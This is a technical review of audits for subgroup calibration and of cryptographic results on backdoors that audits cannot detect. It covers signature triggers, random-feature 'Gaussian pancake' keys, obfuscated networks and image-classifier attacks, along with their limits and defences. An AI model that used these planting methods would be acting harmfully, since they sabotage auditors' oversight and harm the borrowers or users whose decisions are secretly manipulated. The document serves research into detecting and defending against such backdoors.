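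The same paper proves the converse, that any fast method for producing multicalibrated predictors is also a fast weak agnostic learner. Suppose we give such a method a learning problem where some group's rule correlates with the labels, and both labels and predictions run from −1 to +1. If the labels lean one way overall, or the group is tiny, a constant rule is good enough. Otherwise the members' labels must average well above zero. A multicalibrated predictor has to match that average, so it can't give everybody a prediction near zero. Since its predictions are calibrated, their signs agree with the labels more often than not. Taking the sign of each prediction therefore gives a rule whose correlation with the labels is at least $\rho/4 - 4\alpha$, which solves the learning problem.

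This second theorem also applies to auditing, because a fast auditor would make the whole audit-and-correct loop fast. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time is at least $|\mathcal{C}|^t$ for some constant $t$ above zero. If $t$ were a half, the bank's $3^{100}$ rules would take about 10²⁴ steps.

Later work mostly assumes that a learner is available and tries to use it sparingly. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) replaces enumerating the class with a learner that handles records as they arrive. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) shows that its algorithm needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds for a strict form of multicalibration, or $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a smoothed form that tolerates tiny changes in the scores. Neither result reduces the computation needed for a single call to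 the learner.

### Simple groups that are hard to search

Kearns and colleagues independently reached a matching result for yes-or-no decisions instead of probabilities. They call a model unfair to a group if the group's share of the population, multiplied by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate, exceeds a tolerance $\gamma$. In their example, a model approves only Black men and white women. Approval rates are equal for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, but the model refuses every Black woman.

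To find such a group, the auditor treats the model's decisions as labels and looks for a rule that predicts them. Suppose the model approves half of all applicants. If a group exceeds the tolerance by this measure, then its rule or the opposite rule predicts the decisions with accuracy of at least $1/2 + \gamma$. Conversely, if a rule has that accuracy, then it or its opposite defines a group with unfairness of at least $\gamma/2$. The same argument covers false positives if the auditor considers only borrowers who repaid and looks for a rule that predicts which of them the model would have refused.

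Kearns and colleagues could therefore import decades of hardness results from learning theory. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can audit all datasets in polynomial time for any of these classes:

- conjunctions, such as "market trader, under 30, renting";
- linear thresholds, where a person belongs if a weighted sum of their answers passes a cutoff;
- polynomial thresholds, which also multiply answers together.

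These are worst-case results, and the equivalence holds separately for each dataset. If an ordinary learning method works on the bank's data, it works as an auditor there too. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression this way, and Kim and colleagues used ridge regression and decision trees.

Their own example shows how such a method can fail. When the decisions are regressed on race and sex, both coefficients are zero, because neither attribute predicts anything alone. A decision tree that picks the best single question at each step has no reason to make its first split. Checking all four combinations finds the problem immediately, but whoever plants the backdoor can use more attributes. For example, the company could raise the score when an odd number of ten chosen answers are yes and lower it when the number is even. If the answers are independent and evenly split, a rule that leaves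 out even one of the ten shows no bias, and there are 17 trillion sets of ten questions to try.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) assumes that every feature follows an independent bell curve. For groups defined by a linear threshold with a cutoff of zero, it gives an algorithm that gets within any fixed error of the worst group's unfairness in polynomial time. This is of little use for finding narrow groups, because a zero cutoff always selects exactly half the population. For other cutoffs, the paper shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee anything useful, even if it only has to report whether a harmed group exists. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves that the zero-cutoff case is also hard if the permitted error shrinks, even slowly, as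 the number of features grows.

Both papers rely on the learning-with-errors problem, a foundation of modern cryptography. The problem starts with a long list of random vectors, each paired with a number. Either every number is random, or every number is a weighted sum of its vector's entries, with a little noise added and the result reduced to a remainder. The weights are secret and the same for every vector. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell which case holds. The proofs convert the numbers into decisions so that, if the numbers are weighted sums, the secret weights define a group with an unusual approval rate, and if they are random, no such group exists. An efficient and reliable auditor would therefore break the assumption that the problem is hard. Whoever generated the data knows the secret weights and therefore knows the group.

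Auditors can avoid some of this hardness by using tests without sharp cutoffs. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) studies models that spread their probability over $k$ possible labels, such as diagnoses. Tests that switch on abruptly at a cutoff are as hard to search as linear thresholds, but the paper gives an algorithm that searches gradually changing tests in time $k^{O(1/\alpha)}$, which is polynomial in $k$ for a fixed tolerance $\alpha$. At a tolerance of 0.0015, the size of the violation in the bank's four-answer example, the exponent would be in the hundreds.

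### Tests that may query the model or read its code

The hardness results above concern auditors who work from sampled records. Dwork and colleagues examine how much more a test can do if it may query the model or read its code. Their imaginary medical board had to tell real outcomes $y$ from outcomes $\tilde{y}$ generated from the model's own probabilities. A model satisfies outcome indistinguishability if every test $A$ in some family fails at this task, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

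$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,y;p)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde{y};p)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon.$$

For each of the board's four levels of access, there is a bound on the size of a model that passes every test in the family. The bounds use $s$ for the size of a test, $q$ for the number of queries it makes and $d$ for the number of bits that describe a person.

| Level | What the test sees besides the person and outcome | Size of a model that passes |
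|---|---|---|
| No-access | Nothing | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Sample-access | The prediction for that person | $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Oracle-access | Answers to queries about anyone | $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| Code-access | The model's full code | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}}$ |

These requirements fall on whoever builds the model, not on the auditor. They are modest at the first two levels. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and the hidden constants ignored, a model that must withstand ten queries per test would have size on the order of $10^{100}$, and the exponent in the last row would be $2^{100}$. The last row shows that a passing model exists however complicated the real world is, even though the tests may grow with the code they read, but that model would be too large for anyone to build.

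Some of this computation is unavoidable, because a test that can query the model can use the answers in its own calculations. Dwork and colleagues build an example from cliques, sets of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Counting larger cliques is harder, but anyone who can count cliques of one size can easily count those one size up. A test can therefore query the model about small cliques and use the answers to check its predictions about larger ones. Together, tests covering many sizes force the model to solve a problem that requires far more computation than any single test can do. If clique counting is as hard as theorists believe, no efficient model can pass them all.

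They argue from this result that auditors should be able to query a model, because a test that uses queries can check more with the same amount of computation. The result doesn't provide a way to find the right test for a particular model. They also point out that one can learn "an *incorrect* model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". Suppose half of all borrowers are certain to default and half are certain to repay, but no efficient computation can use their forms to tell which are which. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance of default then passes every efficient test, though it is wrong about every individual.

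### When the difficulty helps an attacker

A planted fault can form a hard learning problem, while there is no particular reason to expect this of honest mistakes. The company can't choose the bank's borrowers or their outcomes, but it chooses the predictions and so influences every residual the auditor will examine.

The following example is a derivation from the definitions, not a published result. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true default probability, and suppose the company has a clean model that gives exactly $p^*(x)$. It also has a pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute with a secret key and whose outputs look like coin tosses to any efficient observer without the key. The function selects a set $A$ of forms with mass $\mu$ and assigns each a sign $s(x)$, +1 or −1. The company delivers the model

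$$g(x)=p^*(x)+\delta\,s(x)\ \text{ on } A,\qquad g(x)=p^*(x)\ \text{ elsewhere.}$$

Half the people in $A$ now look riskier than they are, and half look safer. For any group rule $c$ that an auditor can compute efficiently without the key, the average of outcome minus prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y-g(x))]=-\delta\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,s(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in A\}]\approx 0.$$

Market traders, nurses and every other natural group show no bias. Yet the model's own score contains the secret signs, and if the auditor weights the errors by that score, the signs no longer cancel:

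$$\mathbb{E}[g(x)(y-g(x))]=-\delta\,\mathbb{E}[p^*(x)\,s(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in A\}]-\mu\delta^2\approx-\mu\delta^2.$$

The planted shifts make high scores slightly too high and low scores slightly too low. The model passes the tests that use only data on people and outcomes, but fails one that also uses the predictions. Tests of this second kind need little computation because a rule about scores takes a single number as input. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) uses this to derive tests for a broad family of score adjustments from the easy problem of learning unions of intervals on a line.

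The calculation assumes that the clean model is exact and efficient to compute, that forms rarely repeat, and that scores in $A$ leave room for a shift of $\delta$ in either direction. If $\mu$ is 0.005 and $\delta$ is 0.3, the result is −0.00045. If default rates have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the auditor needs roughly 100,000 records to detect this by the standard used earlier (a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detection).

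The company can also remove this signal. Suppose 1,000 borrowers receive a score of 60%, but only 990 of them have a true risk of 60% and the other ten have a true risk of 30%. The expected default rate is 59.7%. If the company changes the score to 59.7%, the score is calibrated again, but the model still overstates the risk of those ten borrowers by almost 30 percentage points.

A second model gets round this trick. Suppose the bank trains its own model $f$, independently of the company, and sets aside records that neither model has seen. For each record it multiplies the disagreement $f(x)-g(x)$ by the error $y-g(x)$. Splitting the error into $(f-g)+(y-f)$ gives

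$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(y-g)]=\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(f-g)(y-f)].$$

If $f$ gives the true probabilities, the last term is zero, and the average product equals the average squared disagreement. The same holds if $f$ is only right on average among people who receive the same pair of scores from the two models. Recalibrating $g$ can't remove the signal unless it also removes the disagreement.

If $f$ is perfect, the models in the pseudorandom example disagree only on $A$. The bank then needs about 22 affected records, or 4,400 in all, the same number it would need if it knew which group to test. If $f$ is typically off by 10 points, in ways unrelated to the secret signs, the bank again needs roughly 100,000 records.

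The harder problem is that honestly trained models have errors too. If $g$ were honestly trained but typically off by five points, and its errors were unrelated to those of $f$, the average product would be 0.0025, more than five times the signal from the planted fault. A positive result shows that $f$ contains information that would improve $g$, but careless training could explain why $g$ lacks it. To suspect tampering, the bank would need to know how large a result honestly trained models usually produce. That result is smaller if the two models are trained on similar data with similar methods, because they then share many of their errors.

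Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a related result for approximately calibrated models. If $f$ is calibrated to within $\alpha$ inside each of $g$'s score bands, of width $\lambda$, then $f$ is closer to the truth than $g$ by at least

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2]-(4\alpha+\lambda),$$

measured in mean squared error. A large disagreement therefore counts against $g$. For the planted fault, though, the first term is only 0.00045, so the guarantee is empty unless $4\alpha+\lambda$ is smaller still.

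So the bank can notice a fault of substantial mass if it can train an honest model accurate enough for the fault to stand out, even when no feasible search would find a rule for the affected group. Identifying the victims is harder. Suppose $f$'s errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the bank lists everyone on whom the models differ by more than 25 points. In the pseudorandom example, only about one person in five on the list would belong to $A$. The bank could review the listed applications by hand, but it couldn't describe whom the company had targeted.

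The earlier limit on rare faults also applies to this comparison, because changing a model on a set of mass $\mu$ can move its calibration error by at most $2\mu$ and its average squared disagreement with the clean model by at most $\mu$. If only forms with a valid digital signature hidden in their digits trigger the backdoor, even a perfect second model would agree with the company's model on practically every record in the file.

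## Theory: backdoors proved undetectable under cryptographic assumptions

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved several backdoors undetectable, among them the one with a hidden signature. Their theorems cover every efficient test, including any subgroup calibration audit that finishes in reasonable time. Auditing a richer class of groups or tightening the tolerance therefore gives the bank no protection. But the theorems apply only to certain models and kinds of access, and they rest on unproved assumptions about which computations are hard.

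### What "undetectable" means

The definition starts from an honest training procedure, $\mathrm{Train}$, that the client has asked for. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms. $\mathrm{Backdoor}$ takes the place of $\mathrm{Train}$ and produces a model $\tilde h$ together with a secret key. $\mathrm{Activate}$ uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ on which the model reverses its decision:

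$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x), \qquad \|x'-x\| \le \gamma.$$

Here +1 and −1 stand for approving and refusing a loan, and $\gamma$ limits how much the key holder may alter the form. If a model gives a score, the key holder can push it to either end of the scale.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the models that $\mathrm{Backdoor}$ produces from those that $\mathrm{Train}$ produces. For every test $A$ that runs in polynomial time,

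$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr| \le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

where $n$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other inverse power of $n$. Black-box undetectability means that this holds for tests that can only query the model. White-box undetectability means that it also holds for tests that read the weights and code.

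Let $A$ be the bank's audit, which draws labelled records, searches the group class and returns 1 if it finds a violation. Suppose 3% of honestly trained models fail it. Then 3% of backdoored models also fail it, to within a negligible difference. The audit can still find badly calibrated models, but its result gives no information about whether a model has a backdoor.

The definition is also why activated inputs must have vanishing density in the data, as Goldwasser and colleagues remark. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so if $\mathrm{Train}$ reliably produces accurate models, $\mathrm{Backdoor}$ must too. A subpopulation attack on market traders can't meet this standard if honest training gets them right. But if honest training often gets some small group badly wrong, one more error of that kind may not be detectable, because the definition only compares the tampered model with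 what $\mathrm{Train}$ would have produced.

### A trigger that only the key holder can produce

A simple version of the black-box construction works on the bank's form with 100 yes-or-no questions. The company splits the answers into 20 blocks of five and decides at random whether each block should contain an odd or an even number of yeses. The model works normally unless all 20 blocks match this secret pattern. A given form matches by chance with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. A broker who knows the pattern can make any form match by changing one answer in each block that doesn't already match, which takes at most 20 changes. One more answer determines the model's decision.

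Anyone who reads the model's code can find this pattern, and anyone who sees enough doctored forms can work it out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the pattern with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret signing key, which turns a message into a signature, and a public verification key, with which anyone can check the signature but not create one. The form now has three parts: the ordinary content $w$, one bit $b$ for the desired decision, and a string $\sigma$. The tampered model is

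$$\tilde h(w,b,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^b & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,b),\\ h(w,b,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An auditor who can only query the model will see a difference from a clean model only after submitting an input with a valid signature. Producing that signature without the signing key would mean breaking the signature scheme. The proof doesn't depend on a particular scheme, because cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function, which is a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography requires at least that such functions exist.

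Onlookers can't copy the backdoor either, a property the paper calls non-replicability. Even someone who chooses many forms for the key holder to doctor, and sees the results, can't use them to doctor a new form, because that would again require forging a signature.

If the bank somehow obtains a doctored form, it could still use it as evidence. It can resubmit the form with one digit of the signature changed and see the score revert. The guarantee protects the company only as long as no doctored form reaches an auditor who recognises it as suspicious.

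A secure signature fits easily in a photograph but not in a form with 100 yes-or-no answers. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the attack for image classifiers. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of chosen pixels, and a verification routine runs beside the network. If the signature is valid, the routine swaps the network's top score with that of a wrong class. The attack doesn't change the network's training, so accuracy on ordinary images stays the same.

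The company could also restrict such a backdoor to market traders by making the model check the applicant's occupation as well as the signature. This variant is a derivation, not a published theorem, but the same proof covers it because the model differs from the honest one on fewer inputs. A trigger limited to one group can therefore be at least as well hidden as one that works for everybody.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

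The signature check sits in plain view of anyone who reads the code, and Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it there. For white-box auditors they use a different construction, which works for models trained with random Fourier features. Such a model has one hidden layer. Each unit in it has a vector $g_i$ of random numbers from a bell curve and a random offset $b_i$, and computes

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr).$$

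Training only sets the weights with which the model adds up these values. The sign of the total is the decision.

The company picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ lies extremely close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. Adding $s$ to an input then rotates the angle inside the cosine by three and a half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. The same happens in every unit:

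$$\phi_i(x+s)\approx-\phi_i(x).$$

The total therefore changes sign too, and with it the decision, unless the total was already very close to zero.

The vectors $g_i$ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of $s$, so theorists call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In other directions they look like ordinary random vectors. Telling this distribution apart from an ordinary random one without knowing $s$ is a continuous form of the learning-with-errors problem. It is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe is infeasible even for quantum computers. Any audit that flagged the tampered models more often than honest ones would give an efficient method for solving these lattice problems.

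The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a proof that it had followed the algorithm would miss the backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

The key can be sparse, changing $d^{1/c}$ of an input's $d$ entries for any constant $c$ the attacker chooses. If $c$ is 4, that is ten entries out of 10,000. But anyone who obtains both an original form and its doctored version can subtract one from the other to get the key $s$, then use it to reverse other applicants' decisions.

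### The audit against each construction

With white-box access to the signature backdoor, an auditor could read the verification key from the code and add the group "forms with a valid signature" to the class. The group is legitimate because membership can be computed from the form, and the auditor doesn't have to search for it. But no record falls in it, because if ordinary borrowers' forms contained valid signatures with any noticeable frequency, collecting forms would be a way to forge signatures. The group's mass $\mu$ is therefore negligible, and so is $2\mu$, the most the backdoor can change the total calibration error.

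An auditor who found code for checking digital signatures would no longer need calibration figures, since a loan model has no legitimate use for it. In the random-feature model, nothing in the code would look suspicious, and the auditor can't specify the group of shifted forms without knowing $s$.

Rarity and difficulty of search are therefore separate barriers. The table compares these two backdoors with the two earlier faults that affected 0.5% of borrowers.

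| Planted fault | Can the auditor write down the affected group? | Affected records among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised risk for a four-answer group | Yes, after a search through 63 million groups | 50 |
| Shifts on a pseudorandom set | Only with the secret key | 50 |
| Signature backdoor, white-box access | Yes, directly from the code | 0 |
| Random-feature backdoor | Only with the secret key | Practically 0 |

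More computing power helps with the four-answer group, and more records help with the faults that affect 50 borrowers. Even with both, an audit based on records has nothing to measure for the signature backdoor.

### From simple networks to modern ones

The 2022 paper's signature backdoor works in any model but is visible in the code, while its white-box backdoors work only in networks with a single hidden layer of random features. Researchers have since tried to extend white-box undetectability to the networks people use in practice.

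*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to plant an undetectable backdoor in any neural network, provided that honest companies also obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. A company might do this to protect its trade secrets or training data. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two equally large programs give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

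That guarantee isn't enough by itself, as Goldwasser and colleagues noted, because a backdoored model differs from the honest one on some inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues combine indistinguishability obfuscation with one-way functions to get a backdoor that white-box auditors can't detect and onlookers can't copy. An auditor who reads the weights can't find the signature check, and so can't specify the group of inputs it picks out. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for real networks. A bank could also avoid this result by refusing obfuscated models, because the proof only shows that a backdoored obfuscated model looks like an honest obfuscated one.

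Two papers from May 2026 work with image classifiers of the kind people train in practice. Both build on another construction from the 2022 paper, whose security depends on the sparse PCA problem being hard to solve. The problem is to decide whether a cloud of random points in many dimensions is round or slightly stretched along a secret direction involving only a few coordinates.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained classifier whose last stages are fully connected layers with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The attacker finds a faint pattern that, when added to an image, pushes the network's internal representation along a secret sparse direction. Small changes to some columns of weights carry this signal through the layers to raise the score of a class the attacker chose.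 The attacker also adds random noise to the altered columns, which masks the changes.

A ready-made classifier has one fixed set of weights, so there is no natural distribution of honest models to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues create such a distribution by adding the noise, without the backdoor, to the original weights. They prove that these noisy versions make the same decisions as the original if the original decides by a large enough margin. Under the sparse PCA assumption, any efficient test's advantage over guessing in telling the backdoored model from these versions vanishes as the layers grow wider.

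In experiments on the CIFAR-10 image collection, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the network. Three standard detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the networks and datasets, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection). But the backdoored models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. A buyer who knew the original model's accuracy would notice even a 1.5-point loss on 10,000 test images, because the standard error of a measured accuracy of 90% is 0.3 points. The theorem describes networks whose width grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular network of ordinary size would pass this comparison.

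Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object to the comparison with noisy models because nobody trains models that way and many modern networks use units other than ReLU. Their attack works on two common architectures, ResNet and Vision Transformer, and changes only the output layer. They find a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. They then amplify the weights along a sparse version of that direction, so that adding a small pattern to an image pushes it from one class into the other.

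This attack targets one class of inputs, which brings it closer than the other constructions to a group-conditioned trigger, although the classes are based on what an image shows rather than who a person is. Eggen and colleagues tried five defences, and none removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They show that detecting the backdoor amounts to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights. They conjecture that this is infeasible in practice, but they don't prove that the backdoor is undetectable. Their evidence therefore doesn't rule out that an untried audit could detect it.

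### Backdoors that unlimited computing can't reveal

All the proofs so far assume that the auditor's computing power is limited. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed that condition for networks of any depth that meet three requirements:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix $A$ of random bell-curve numbers, which compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ values, and training leaves this matrix alone.
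- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The trainer first picks a secret vector $z$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws the rows of $A$ at random from those whose dot product with $z$ is nearly zero. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$, the rest of the network receives almost the same values for $x+z$ as for $x$. Adding $z$ therefore changes every entry of the input but barely changes the output, whereas the key holder in the bank example could reverse a decision. This backdoor could help someone disguise an input without changing how a filter treats it.

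Honest random matrices also contain such vectors, so an auditor with unlimited time could find one in either an honest or a backdoored model by trying every combination of signs. The trainer's method slightly favours matrices with many such vectors, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nearly all honest matrices have about the same number, so the bias is small. The total variation distance between the two distributions of models, which is the largest difference in alarm rates that any test can achieve, is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$ up to logarithmic factors. This bound applies to subgroup audits with any group class and any amount of computing power.

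An efficient test comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of all the numbers in the matrix. Forcing $Az$ towards zero makes this sum slightly smaller. Suppose a model compresses a million inputs to 10,000 values, so that $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1. In an honest model the sum averages $10^{10}$, with a standard deviation of about 141,000. The backdoor lowers the average by 10,000, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is far too small to show whether a single model has a backdoor. By the standard used earlier (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), an auditor could detect the shift by averaging over about 1,600 models from the same company, if each had its own random matrix and key. These figures are calculated from the paper's formulas.

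Bogdanov and colleagues also ask whether the key gives its holder an advantage over outsiders. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing how similar the outputs are for the key holder's input pairs and for the best pair an efficient outsider can find. A strength above 1 means that the key holder has an advantage. In the example above, the strength would be on the order of $10^{25}$, ignoring constants and assuming that the later layers preserve distances exactly.

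They report that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor has a strength below 1, meaning that somebody without the key can efficiently find more powerful manipulations than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that manipulations made with their key require much smaller changes to an input than naturally occurring ones. The proof of undetectability still holds, but if outsiders can manipulate an honest random-feature model at least as well as the key holder can, the bank has reason to avoid that type of model even when it trusts the company.

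### Where a defender provably wins

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender receives a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input activates a backdoor. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest yes-or-no model $f$ from a known class.
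2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from the distribution to serve as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a model $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ except on a set of mass at most $\varepsilon$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of models. To win, the defender labels a sample of other inputs with the model it received and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. If the prediction disagrees with the model's answer, the input is suspect. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

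Suppose $d$ is 26 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. With about 5,100 sampled inputs, the chance that any of them is altered is at most 0.5%, as is the chance that the learning method predicts the honest answer wrongly. A single prediction therefore fails at most about 1% of the time. If the backdoor affected fewer inputs, the defender could use a larger sample and do better. Rarity makes the fault harder to detect in a calibration audit, but it helps this defender, who already has the suspicious input and only needs clean examples to compare it with.

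Detection depends on the trigger being chosen at random. In a class of models that each approve exactly one form, changing which form a model approves turns it into another member of the class, and the defender cannot tell from either model which came first. If the attacker could choose both models after seeing the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess.

In the bank example, the game applies to a company that must alter its model to harm one randomly chosen applicant when that person submits their ordinary form, so the target population is one person. The game doesn't apply to Snoogle's customers, because their forms carry signatures that the key holder made and that never appear in ordinary data.

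The result narrows further when computing is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn. One also exists for decision trees of moderate size when all inputs are equally likely, and its check takes no longer than running one tree. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and suitable pseudorandom functions exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all programs of moderate size. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so the same limit would apply to a defence meant to work for every neural network.

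### Do the assumptions still hold in late 2026?

The constructions depend on different assumptions. The last column shows the theoretical upper bound on a test's advantage, which is the difference between its alarm rates for backdoored and honest models.

| Backdoor | Assumption behind undetectability | Greatest advantage of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-way functions exist | Negligible, for efficient black-box tests |
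| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | Negligible, for efficient tests |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Negligible, for efficient tests |
| Pre-trained classifiers (Choudhary and colleagues) | Sparse PCA is hard | Tends to zero as layers widen, for efficient tests |
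| Latent directions (Eggen and colleagues) | A conjecture about two unknown distributions | No proved limit |
| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | None | About $\sqrt{m/n}$, for any test |

RSA, an older and widely used cryptographic system, is secure only while nobody can factor its keys. Progress in factoring, including recent AI-assisted work, threatens short RSA keys but breaks none of the assumptions in the table. The signature backdoor can use any secure signature scheme, and Ngo and colleagues note that attackers can choose one designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how small neural networks can check lattice-based signatures.

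Better factoring would help the auditor only if the attacker had used a short RSA key. In that case, an auditor with white-box access could read the verification key from the model, factor it, sign a form and see the backdoor work.

Lattice problems have a different structure from factoring, and faster factoring of RSA numbers doesn't make them easier. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues argued that cryptographers have extensively examined the assumptions that these problems are hard while setting standards for the quantum era, and that breaking the assumptions would have consequences across all of computing. Their proof of undetectability doesn't use these assumptions, but they need them to show that outsiders can't find equally good pairs of inputs. Confidence in these assumptions rests on a long record of failed attacks. Nobody has proved that even one-way functions exist, and such a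 proof would also settle whether P equals NP.

The sparse PCA assumption provides a smaller security margin. Its support comes from the presumed hardness of the planted clique problem, which is to determine whether someone has hidden a group of fully connected points in a random network of $n$ points. No polynomial-time method is known for small groups, but exhaustive search takes only about $n^{\log n}$ steps, far fewer than the exponential time that cryptographers usually want an attack to need.

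If one of these assumptions failed, auditors would gain new tools, but their calibration figures would look the same. For example, a fast method for lattice problems would let a white-box auditor recover $s$ from the weights of a random-feature model without using any borrowers' records.

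## Experiments: how well subgroup auditors find small groups

Proofs about audits mostly concern the worst case. In practice, an auditor has a few thousand records and an ordinary learning method, and success depends on how the model's errors are spread. Several teams have measured how well such audits work, but all of them, including Kim and colleagues in their multiaccuracy paper, tested only honestly trained models.

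The experiments show how well auditors find accidental errors. The results should carry over to a planted error of the same size in an equally recognisable group, because the auditor works from the same records and residuals in both cases. But an attacker can choose a group that is harder to recognise. The results also give no evidence about triggers, because ordinary records hardly ever contain them.

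### Fitting a simple learner to the errors

Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to classify faces as male or female, using more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The network was right 98.4% of the time on other photographs from the same collection. They then audited it on two new collections, LFW+a and PPB. The auditor was a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They gave it the correct answers and a compressed description of each image from a separate network, but no information about race or skin colour.

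They also audited a model that predicts income from census data and one that predicts an invented disease from real health records in the UK Biobank. For both, they used a decision tree at most five splits deep. The tree's inputs excluded race and sex for the income data, and sex and age for the health data.

After each audit, the model was corrected and audited again. If the corrections reduce errors in a group that nobody named, the auditor must have found at least part of the problem.

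| Data | Group | Share of data | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (LFW+a) | Everyone | 100% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| | Black women | 2.1% | 20.4% | 8.2% |
| | Non-Black men | 76.3% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Faces (PPB) | Everyone | 100% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| | Dark-skinned women | 21.4% | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| Income | Everyone | 100% | 19.3% | 14.7% |
| | Black women | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| Disease | Everyone | 100% | 18.9% | 16.0% |
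| | Older women | 15.0% | 36.8% | 26.5% |

On PPB, 855 labelled faces were enough for the auditor to give its highest scores to women of all skin colours in the first round and to dark-skinned women in particular in the second. On LFW+a, however, the correction raised the error for non-Black men fivefold, from a very low level. In the income data, the improvement for Black women amounts to about two people in a test set of 15,060.

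Black women make up only 2.1% of LFW+a, but they belong to a larger group that the model also classified badly. Women make up 21% of the data, and the model's error on them was 23.1%, so the auditor could find that group first. A planted fault need not sit inside a larger group with the same problem, so it could be harder to find.

The bank's four-answer fault, a shift of 0.3 for 0.5% of borrowers, shows how much this matters. About 27% of borrowers give any one of the four answers, and their average residual is only 0.3 × 0.005 / 0.27, or about 0.0056. A decision tree has to notice this gap to make a correct first split. With the 27,200 records that would be enough for a full search of the class, the gap has a standard error of about 0.007. The form has 96 irrelevant questions, and some of them will almost certainly show a larger gap by luck, so the tree will probably start with the wrong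 question. It would take roughly 650,000 records for the right first split to stand four standard errors above zero. (This uses the same idealised variance as the earlier calculations.)

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor will miss mistakes that are too complicated for it, but conclude that the affected groups are easy to identify in many realistic settings.

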